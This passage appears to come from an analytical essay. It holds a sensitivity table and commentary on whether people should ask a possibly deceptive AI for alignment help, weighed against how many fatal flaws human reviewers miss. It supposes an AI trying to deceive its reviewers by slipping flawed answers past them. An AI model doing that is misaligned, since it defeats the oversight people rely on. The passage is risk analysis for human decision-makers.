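| Assumption | d | u | s₀ | s₁ | Survival if the group asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7% | 32% | 50% | 90% | 58.5% |
| A sound answer is half as likely | 8.5% | 16% | 50% | 90% | 51.8% |
| A useful answer helps half as much | 7% | 32% | 50% | 70% | 52.5% |
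| The baseline is better | 7% | 32% | 70% | 90% | 71.1% |
| Reviewers miss 60% of fatal flaws | 42% | 52% | 50% | 90% | 41.0% |

The decision reverses only in the last row. If the other figures stay as they are in the starting case, asking is worthwhile as long as reviewers miss fewer than about 34% of fatal flaws. People who believe in a middle range expect reviewers to do better than that against an AI capable enough to help, while Yudkowsky expects them to do far worse. Nobody has measured what share of fatal flaws reviewers miss when an AI is trying to deceive them.

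For someone with a very bleak baseline, disagreement about how likely the AI is to give a sound answer matters more. If s₀ is 10%, asking is worthwhile in every row of the table. It would be worthwhile even if reviewers missed every flaw, since a 0.3 chance of a sound answer times 90% is 27%. Without any useful checking, asking is better whenever the chance of a sound answer is above s₀/s₁, which here is about 11%. Anyone that pessimistic who still refuses to ask must think the AI would almost never give a sound answer.
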